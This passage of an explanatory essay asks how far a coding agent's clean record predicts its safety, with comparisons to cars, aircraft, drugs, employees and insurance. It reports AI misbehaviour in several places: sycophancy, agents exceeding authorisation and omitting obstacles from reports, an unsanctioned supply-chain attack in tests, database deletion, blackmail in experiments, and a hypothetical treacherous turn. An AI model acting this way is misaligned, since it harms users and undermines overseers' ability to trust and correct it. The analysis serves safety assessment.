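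These figures can also help in choosing a weight. Williams and colleagues published the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content before and after each of three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The rate more than doubled in six of the 27 comparisons, so a weight of 0.5 would have been too high about a fifth of the time. A weight of 0.25 would have been too high twice, and a weight of 0.1 once, when extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. The two largest rises were both in extremist content, which was the rarest category before each rise. Chance may explain much of these rises, because ratios between very small counts vary widely, but the failure that worries the company is also rare.

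A model can also develop a fault that its predecessor didn't have, as when calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. For faults like that, giving any weight to the predecessor's record is unsafe.

Williams and colleagues also looked at how much each rate varied from week to week while the same model was in use. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change between successive models, but above the 75th percentile this reversed, so the largest changes came with a change of model. For a typical failure, then, the predecessor's record may be about as good a guide as the model's own record from a few weeks earlier. But the variation within a deployment also makes it doubtful that even a single model has a constant failure rate, as the rule of three requires.

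The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI changed its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and made other adjustments during these deployments, so some of the variation within a model reflects these deliberate changes. Weekly samples are also smaller, so some of the variation may be noise. OpenAI also says in its post on measuring alignment that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models.

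The data also come from ordinary chat and exclude business accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. None of the 20 categories covers the destruction of data. A company could reasonably use the same method to measure how much its own agent's failure rates have changed between versions, but it shouldn't assume that these numbers apply to its agent.

### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

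GPT-4o's earlier record gave little warning of how the new version would behave. The model had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in that time. Anyone going by that history would have expected the new version to behave much like the old one. OpenAI also expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance.

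OpenAI had changed the training in several ways at once, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trying to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Arguing that each difference between two versions is small may therefore not be enough to justify giving the earlier version's record a high weight.

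The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

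ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when GPT‑4o became sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the sycophancy showed up in ordinary conversation. If a coding agent's deletion rate rose from 1 in a million tasks to 1 in 100,000, a company running 20,000 tasks a day would see a deletion every five days on average, so a weekend of monitoring would probably miss the increase.

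### A model that became worse at staying within its task

GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer parallel to the coding agent. When its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3, 2026, it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. The previous-rate baseline would have predicted that GPT-6.1 Astra would stay in scope about as well as its predecessor, and extending the trend would have predicted an improvement.

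OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, as Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* reported. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about the work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that in internal tests the model could press on with a task without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

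If that trade-off is general, an improvement in one respect can make the earlier model's record less reliable in another. A coding agent that gives up less easily will finish more database migrations, but it may also be more likely to delete old tables that block a migration.

A shared base model doesn't settle how much an earlier model's record should count either. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and correct the deceptive behaviour with further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to its system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).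 So GPT-6 Astra's record was apparently a fair guide to GPT-6.2 on most of these tests, even though GPT-6.1 had gone wrong.

The earlier improvement also depended on who was testing and how. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. The institute noted that the models' awareness of being in a simulation could have affected the results. Still, from Sol to Astra, serious flags halved in OpenAI's simulation while these attacks became more than four times as frequent. A company therefore needs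 a separate weight for each kind of failure and each set of conditions.

### Arguing from safe operation before a change

Engineers who assess self-driving cars have tried to make this kind of inference rigorous. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to two unknown failure rates, one before a change and one after it. The change can be a new version of the car's software or a new environment. The assessor also has to state beliefs about how the two rates are related. The method still assumes that the failure rate is constant within each period and that the miles are independent.

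Applying an earlier model's record to its successor depends crucially on the belief that the change did no harm. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) develops the argument for a car that has supposedly been improved. Salako and Muhammad summarise this line of work as supporting claims about safety after a change when the change is assumed to be an improvement. Related results show that evidence from earlier operation helps when data from after the change are scarce.

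The 2026 paper by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues contains an example in which a car with unchanged software moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 80 per cent sure that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in winter, and equally sure of this for summer. The assessor is also 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse than winter, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. The assessor wants to support the claim that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

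After 200 clean summer scenarios, the published confidence in this claim is 84.4 per cent with no winter record and about 89.9 per cent with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, a weight of 0.12. This weight shrinks as the winter record grows, because more winter driving can't remove the assessor's 10 per cent doubt about whether summer is worse.

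The published confidence figures look too high. The paper omits the proof, and a prior can fit all the stated beliefs but give only about 83 per cent without the winter record and 85 per cent with it. This prior includes a 10 per cent chance that the car never fails in winter but just misses the limit in summer. The winter record would then add about two percentage points at most, instead of more than five.

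The example also requires clean records in both seasons and a car that hasn't changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates, the most important case for AI models, to future work. An assessor can compare weather and traffic statistics to argue that summer is easier than winter, but has no comparably simple way to compare two language models. In the 27 comparisons of disallowed content among OpenAI's models, the rate rose in 14 and fell in 13, so assuming that each model was no worse than the last would have been wrong about half the time. To be 90 per cent sure that a new model is no worse, a company would need specific evidence, such as a test of both versions on the same risky tasks. For GPT-6.1 Astra, tests for staying in scope gave evidence against this, so the argument would have failed at that step.

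The old record is easier to reuse if safety depends mainly on something that didn't change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a conventional safety system might keep a car's overall failure rate low and roughly constant even while its machine-learning software evolves. For the coding agent, this could be the small program that checks its delete commands. They call the assumption only a first approximation, because new software changes which failures the safety system has to catch. If the old agent always removed files with a delete command, and the new one sometimes overwrites them with empty files, the program could miss the loss despite a perfect record of checking delete commands.

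## Comparisons with cars, aircraft, medicines and people

People have to decide how far to trust new cars, drugs and colleagues while their records are still short. They usually treat each one as a member of a group with a longer history, which statisticians call a reference class. An employer hiring a database administrator, for example, can start from some idea of how often administrators delete the wrong table, without knowing how often this one will.

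A coding agent belongs to many reference classes. It can be grouped with other software, with other models from the same maker, or with workers who have permission to delete files. Each class would give a different base rate, and statistics alone can't settle which to use. Choosing one requires an argument by analogy that the group's history is informative about the new agent.

### A test for any analogy

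Philosophers disagree about whether good analogies follow a general pattern. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) summarises John Norton's view that each analogy depends on a particular fact about the two cases rather than on a formal scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of an engineer who builds a fluid model to predict the stresses in a planned structure. This works because similar equations govern the flow of an ideal fluid and the twisting of a solid object, even though water and steel have little else in common.

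A track record therefore helps predict a new case only if the mechanism that made the record predictive is also present in that case. Ten years of safe driving predict an eleventh because the same person, with the same habits, is still driving. If a stranger takes over the car, its ten safe years are very weak evidence about the next one.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because they also run on machine-learned software that their makers keep updating. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it gives.

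| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The gap in serious injuries is too large to be due to chance. Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it is unlikely to be more than about 15 per cent of the human rate.

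Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a difference to be statistically significant. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over this distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles RAND requires, and one fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is only a rough guide, and Waymo advises against using it because crash rates vary so much from place to place. As indirect evidence, Waymo cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

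The record also provides much less evidence about any single city. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta over 8.6 million miles, but an average human driver would have about a 15 per cent chance of having none over the same distance. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The human benchmark is imperfect. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, covers little or no driving in snow, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses the complaint that the comparison is too easy. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. But as Quartz (2026) reported, the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, and critics want more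 independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners.

Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions, which is the most important detail for predicting the behaviour of a new AI model. It does so because separate analyses would have less statistical power, and it notes that researchers did the same with automatic braking. The total is therefore a good guide to the next version only if whatever kept the earlier ones safe is still working. For this, Waymo relies on a release process that checks each candidate against set criteria, and it uses the crash record to check that process afterwards.

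An AI developer could make the same argument. It would count how often its release process had let through a model that behaved worse than expected, instead of counting an old model's tasks towards a new model. OpenAI's process let through the sycophantic version of GPT-4o but stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. However, this record grows slowly because each release is a single trial. After ten good releases in a row, a developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one release in four is bad.

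### Aircraft

The usual target for catastrophic failures of an airliner is no more than 1 in a billion flight hours, which makers can't demonstrate by test flying. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation regulators ask the maker to show that it followed demanding design and verification practices, not to prove statistically that design faults, including software faults, are rare enough. The British nuclear regulator also wants independent checks, including statistical tests, but usually applies this approach to systems with less extreme targets.

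People trust a new airliner because earlier aircraft built in the same way have flown safely. This inference is plausible because engineers can check conventional software against specific requirements, and those checks find many of the faults that would otherwise cause accidents. Bishop and colleagues point out that machine learning undermines these methods in self-driving cars. It also undermines them in coding agents, because the developer has no specification to compare the weights with. A good development process still has some value, but decades of safe flight under aviation's rules are not evidence that similar rules would work for language models.

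Even in aviation, people can trust a new design too much because of an earlier version's record. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its larger engines sat further forward, which affected how it handled. Boeing compensated with software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. Regulators certified the aircraft as an amendment to the existing design, and pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it after a short computer course. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

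The millions of safe flights by earlier 737s were good evidence about the parts that hadn't changed in the 737 MAX, but no evidence about its new software. Similarly, a coding agent's track record might not predict its behaviour after its maker starts rewarding it more strongly for finishing difficult jobs, even if it keeps its name, its tools and most of its training.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX as an example of how badly an assessment can go wrong, and propose a way to allow for this. Suppose an assessor has confidence *p<sub>L</sub>* that the chance of an accident per flight is at most *q<sub>L</sub>*, and is sure that it is no higher than *q<sub>H</sub>* even if the assessment is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next flight is then at most

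*p<sub>L</sub>q<sub>L</sub>* + (1 − *p<sub>L</sub>*)*q<sub>H</sub>*.

With 99 per cent confidence in a limit of 1 in a billion, and a worst case of 1 in 1,000, the result is about 1 in 100,000. This is ten thousand times higher than the claimed limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) supposed that 10 per cent of new airliner types had a 1 in 100 chance of an accident per flight. A passenger on a newly certified type would then face a risk of about 1 in 1,000, however safe the other 90 per cent were. These inputs are invented. Bishop and colleagues say that a regulator would need to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much.

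Accident-free service reduces the bound, because very dangerous aircraft don't stay accident-free for long. In one example, an assessor who starts with 80 per cent confidence in a limit of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free flights to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

The coding agent gets through this stage much faster. Suppose the company is 90 per cent sure that the agent makes at most 1 unauthorised deletion in 10 million tasks, and thinks the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. Before any use, the bound on the expected rate is about 1 in 10,000, or two deletions a day. By the same method, one clean day reduces the bound to about 2 in a million, and 15 clean days reduce it to about 1 in 4 million. These bounds are on an expected rate, so they can't replace a limit with 95 per cent confidence. But a short record can rule out a terrible agent, even though it takes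 far longer to tell a good agent from one that is slightly too risky.

### Medicines

Drug developers also widen use in steps. In phase 1, they typically give the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 usually involves up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 often involves several hundred to 3,000 patients, whom researchers randomly assign to the new drug or a comparison treatment.

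If a drug seriously harms 1 person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74 per cent chance of including no case. A trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Even then, a single case may not show that the drug caused the harm, because people also fall ill without it.

The United States approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in babies, in 1998. Before approval, researchers had found five cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among about 4,600 others, a difference small enough to be chance. Health authorities suspended the vaccine within a year, after doctors reported more cases. Researchers later estimated that it caused the obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran trials with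 more than 60,000 infants.

Monitoring a medicine after approval can find side effects that trials miss, but doctors don't report every case, and the reports don't show how many people took the medicine. Regulators therefore often have to use large sets of medical records to estimate how often a side effect occurs. A company has the same problem if it monitors an AI system by relying on engineers to complain about missing files.

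A coding agent would quickly complete as many tasks as a large drug trial has participants. It does 3,000 tasks in less than four hours and 30,000 in a day and a half. As in a randomised drug trial, the company could also assign similar tasks at random to the old and new versions, which would separate the effect of the new model from the effect of a change in the work.

An AI agent lacks the stability that lets a drug's track record accumulate. A tablet sold today contains the same active ingredient as one sold twenty years ago, and human bodies still process it in much the same way, so makers of generic drugs can rely on the original trials if they show that the same ingredient reaches the bloodstream at a similar rate and in similar amounts. A new molecule from the same chemical family needs its own trials. Moving an unchanged model to another server is fairly close to selling a generic,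 whereas retraining it is more like altering the molecule.

Surveillance is also less useful against slow harms because models are replaced quickly. If the agent corrupts a backup and nobody notices, the company may discover the damage only when it needs to restore the data. By then it may have replaced the agent, so the finding will come too late to affect its decision about that version.

### People

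Employers judge newcomers by references from people who saw them do similar work and by a probation period, often three to six months. Licensing bodies in some professions also require examinations and a minimum amount of practice. The United States, for example, generally requires airline co-pilots to have 1,500 flying hours.

These records are tiny as statistical evidence. An employee who does ten tasks a day completes about 650 in a three-month probation. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 failure in 217 tasks, yet the employer may then give this person the password to the customer database. A co-pilot's 1,500 hours without an accident would give an upper limit of 1 accident in 500 hours, a rate no airline could survive. So a clean record can't be the main reason for trusting either of them. It shows that they have coped with a range of ordinary situations,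 and the rest of the trust comes from what everyone already knows about people.

There is still a good case for treating an AI agent like a new employee. It takes instructions in ordinary language and has similar permissions, and its manager can't inspect its reasons directly and has to judge it by its conduct. Employers usually start new staff on small jobs and review their work closely, which makes sense for an agent too. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), one commercial property firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee, but had to take out a special policy instead.

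The comparison with employees is weaker as a basis for prediction. A reference is useful because the person being hired is the same person who did the earlier work. People usually change slowly, and a manager would notice if someone else came in under the same name. Each new release of an AI agent is roughly equivalent to that kind of replacement.

People also share a psychology, which helps predict how someone will act in situations their record doesn't cover. A manager doesn't need to see a new administrator complete 300,000 tasks to be confident that they won't erase the company's accounts to free disk space. The administrator understands why the accounts matter, expects to be blamed for losing them and has spent a lifetime among people with similar assumptions. An AI agent may reason differently. In OpenAI's example, an agent disabled security alerts because it had been instructed not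 to send Slack messages. Competence at difficult work is reasonable evidence of common sense in a person, but tests are needed to support the same inference about a model.

Copies of a model have identical weights, so a request that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. Two human administrators may make the same mistake, but they have different habits, and the second often catches the first one's error. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* contrasts an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with an AI system that may repeat a mistake across a whole customer base before anyone notices.

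One large advantage of copying is that testers can put a model through the same situation a thousand times. A person would remember the earlier attempts, but a model can start afresh each time. Because its answers usually contain some randomness, the runs show how often it goes wrong in that situation. If the agent gets 3,000 identical requests to clear a full disk by noon and never deletes anything it shouldn't, the company can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 for that request. An employer couldn't get such a figure from a reference or a probation period. However, the figure covers only a situation that somebody thought to test, and it is less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as people do when they know someone is watching.

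On balance, the comparison with people is more useful for choosing precautions than for predicting failure rates. Phil Dawson, head of AI policy at the specialist insurer Armilla, told Newsmax that replacing human oversight challenges "some of the fundamental logic of existing insurance coverage". National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* likewise argues that older policies rest on assumptions about human decision-making that don't fit AI well. The insurer QBE sees less of a change, at least for cyber insurance. It calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*.

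### Weighing a thin record against a group

Insurers have a standard way to combine a newcomer's own history with the average of its group. They call it credibility theory, and Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* describes its purpose as producing more stable and accurate estimates than either source would give alone. Mahler and Dean, in *Credibility*, cover it in a chapter that actuaries study for their examinations. In its simplest form,

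estimate = *Z* × (own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (group average), where *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*).

Here *n* is the newcomer's exposure, and *k* is the exposure at which its own record gets as much weight as the group average. To find *k*, an actuary divides the typical random variation in one member's results by the variation between members' true rates. The more those true rates differ, the smaller *k* is and the sooner the newcomer's own record outweighs the group average.

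For rare failures, *k* is roughly the group's average rate divided by the variance of its members' rates. Suppose coding agents average 1 unauthorised deletion per 100,000 tasks, and the standard deviation between agents is also 1 per 100,000. Then *k* is 100,000 tasks, so a new agent is treated as if it had already done 100,000 tasks and made one unauthorised deletion.

| Clean tasks by the new agent | Weight on its own record (*Z*) | Estimated rate |
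|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20,000 (1 day) | 0.17 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 300,000 (15 days) | 0.75 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1.5 million (75 days) | 0.94 | 1 in 1.6 million |

A single deletion in the first 15 days would double the estimate to 1 in 200,000. The increase would be much larger under conservative Bayesian inference, because this formula is designed to give the best estimate on average rather than the worst case. For the same reason, the company cannot claim 1 in 400,000 as an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence.

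The answer depends heavily on *k*. If the standard deviation between agents were only 1 in a million, *k* would be 10 million tasks. The agent's 15 clean days would then get a weight of 3 per cent, and the estimate would barely change, to 1 in 103,000.

Car insurers can estimate these quantities from very large numbers of drivers. A well-known study of Canadian car insurance by Bailey and Simon, as summarised by the actuarial exam-preparation provider The Infinite Actuary, found that even one car's record for one year helped to predict its claims the next year. The weight that record deserved depended on how narrowly the insurer defined the class, because members of a narrow class have more in common and differences between their records are more likely to be luck. A company choosing a reference class for its agent faces the same trade-off. A class of all coding agents is large but varied,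 while "the last three versions from this maker, with these tools" is much more relevant but far too small to estimate *k* reliably.

### How insurers treat AI risks

Insurers have little data to put into such a formula. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the risks of AI agents are hard to price, partly because there is relatively little claims history. Many older policies don't mention AI and so may cover it by default. The industry calls this "silent" coverage, and insurers have begun to replace it with explicit terms.

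By December 2025, several major insurers had begun asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Fasken's *Insurers Could Pull Back From AI Coverage* (2025). AI Central's *The coverage gap* names AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026, ISO, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation.

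It is unclear how many insurers use the AI exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that he didn't know. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead. *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, found that AI exclusions were not yet widespread in cyber policies, so a company may well be covered if someone else's agent attacks it. The agent's operator is in a weaker position, because its policy may not cover damage to others.

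In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber insurance policies are generally written for losses caused by an intruder, whereas this agent had valid credentials. It adds that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

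Insurers worry most about many losses at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will almost never see more than 25. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and it fails everywhere together, the average is still ten a year, but there will be 1,000 claims in about one year in 100 and none in the others. A long period without claims would be weak evidence of safety, since the 1,000 clean records would amount to little more than one. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a shared model, AI Central reports. Artzt and deVadoss compare this with nuclear power, where no insurer would offer unlimited cover for an accident and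 the US Congress intervened with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

Other insurers do sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re insures companies that design models and companies that use them. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell plans to offer a policy from January 2027 covering small and medium-sized American businesses when their AI agents exceed their authority or act without required approval. Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities and examines the client's risk management before offering cover, rather than waiting for a claims history. It still turns down medical diagnostics and mental health applications.

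## Failures that a clean record cannot rule out

A clean record is evidence against a failure only if that failure could have happened during the recorded tasks. Some failures happen only in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. For example, an agent might delete backups without authorisation only when no other administrator has access to the server, and the company may never have run it under that condition.

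### Two hypotheses that predict the same record

Suppose the company is unsure whether its coding agent is reliable or conditional. A reliable agent never deletes data without authorisation, while a conditional agent behaves just as well until some condition *C* arises and then deletes something. To update its odds that the agent is conditional, the company multiplies them by the probability that a conditional agent would produce this record, divided by the probability that a reliable one would. If *C* has never arisen, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. A company that started with a 5 per cent suspicion should still have it after 300,000 clean tasks, or 30 million.

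The record is worth a little more if *C* turns up occasionally. Say it arises at random in one task in a million, the conditional agent always fails when it does, and somebody always notices. The conditional agent then has a chance of about *e*<sup>−0.3</sup>, or 0.74, of completing 300,000 tasks cleanly. The suspicion falls to

0.05 × 0.74 / (0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95) ≈ 0.038.

Fifteen clean days were enough to support the claim of fewer than 1 deletion in 100,000 tasks, but they reduce a 5 per cent suspicion only to about 3.8 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 1.65 million clean tasks, or 83 days, and the agent is in service for only 75.

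| How often *C* arises | Suspicion after 300,000 clean tasks | Suspicion after 1.5 million clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100,000 | 0.3% | practically zero |
| 1 task in a million | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 task in 10 million | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Never in this company's work | 5% | 5% |

This is consistent with the rule of three, because an agent that fails only when a one-in-a-million condition *C* arises does fail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. But its failure rate is how often *C* arises multiplied by how often the agent fails when it does, and the company can change how often *C* arises without changing the agent. If a new assignment makes *C* arise in one task in 1,000, the same agent will make 20 unauthorised deletions a day.

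The calculation also assumes that *C* occurs at random, which is often wrong. *C* could be a date, or a week in which the company switches off its logging to move to a new system. A hundred companies could then pool their records of 30 million clean tasks and still have no information about *C*. A track record is evidence only about the conditions it has sampled, and a company can identify those conditions only if its logs describe the circumstances of each task as well as the outcome.

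### Reasons to suspect a hidden condition

This is a version of the philosophical problem of induction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past observations logically guarantees that the future will resemble them. Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. Nelson Goodman's version is the closest to the case of the coding agent. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it fits "all emeralds are green".

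A clean record never rules out failure in some new case *C*, but this alone is a poor reason to distrust an AI agent, because the same is true of bridges and sunrises. Nobody gives a 5 per cent probability to emeralds being "grue" (green until some date and blue afterwards), because nothing we know about emeralds would make them change colour on a date. The disagreement about AI is therefore mostly about how likely failure in *C* seemed before the record was considered, which depends on whether there is a mechanism that would make a model behave well in every case so far and badly in *C*.

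In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this failure in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which better software leads to fewer car crashes and other safety gains, so people infer that smarter systems are safer. Researchers then test a much more capable AI in a closed environment, and its behaviour gives them more confidence as it becomes more intelligent. When they let it out, it acts against them.

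Here *C* is "the AI can get away with it", which makes the record even less useful than in the simple calculation. An AI that is waiting for its chance has a reason to make its record look good, and better as it learns what people want. Both hypotheses therefore predict an improving trend.

An AI can also turn harmful after a clean record that involved no deception. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are limited, the best way to do that is to be helpful and make money, so it does. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. Its goal never changed and its earlier good conduct was sincere, but the record came from a period when the harmful option wasn't available to it.

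### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish the time before an AI could escape human correction from the time after. Engineers can observe a failure in the first period, change the system and try again, but a sufficiently bad failure in the second leaves nobody able to try again. The methods have to work in the second period, although all the evidence comes from the first. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes them as saying that the central difficulty is crossing "the gap between before and after".

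Yudkowsky develops the point in a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, with examples from engineering and war. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests in a vacuum chamber and a centrifuge would not have reproduced those eleven months. His other spacecraft example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA lost the ability to correct. In 1982 NASA sent it a software update to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another.

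Yudkowsky chose these cases because they ended badly, and Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before it failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such projects fail. They do show that a careful test can still leave out the condition that matters. His argument applies only to failures that remove the means of recovery, as when an agent erases the backups along with the database. After most of a coding agent's possible failures, the company can still restore a file and restrict the agent.

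### Failures with and without a strategy

Only some of these failures need a model that plans ahead. In his talk *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2025), Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that to scheme, a model must pursue a goal, understand its own situation, and conclude that deception would serve the goal. A coding agent that doesn't meet all three requirements could still delete data when it faces a situation unlike any in its training, or when it gains a new ability, as in Bostrom's electrode example.

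Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes coherent misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. In coherent misalignment, one consistent set of bad aims influences most of what a model does. In context-dependent misalignment, bad aims or conduct appear only under particular conditions, and the model may be "genuinely safe" otherwise. Either kind can involve concealment. Anthropic treats the two as ends of a scale and suggests measuring a model's position by the fraction of all possible inputs that would trigger misaligned processing, assuming that such processing could be detected perfectly.

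Context-dependent misalignment can arise even if nobody rewarded the bad behaviour. According to Anthropic, a model can learn the behaviour from pre-training text, and later training may suppress it in only some situations. The company believes this is why Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in experiments. Unbalanced training examples can also teach a model a bad general habit, even if each example is harmless.

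Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous than a narrow fault, because a coherently misaligned model could recognise its best opportunities and combine many small actions. It also considers coherent misalignment easier to find, since more situations would reveal it. A model with a narrow fault could pass even adversarial tests without deceiving anyone, because the fault wouldn't be active during them.

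In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects to a similar division in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. He points out that the special context could be the model's confidence that it is in neither training nor a test, or that it has a lot to gain. The objection seems right. A fraction of all possible inputs differs from the frequency of *C* in the calculation above, and a condition that is narrow on Anthropic's scale could cover most of one company's work. If so, ordinary use would soon expose the fault. A condition such as unusual power over important systems is worse, because it is rare in both tests and use until somebody grants that power.

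### Warning signs from small failures

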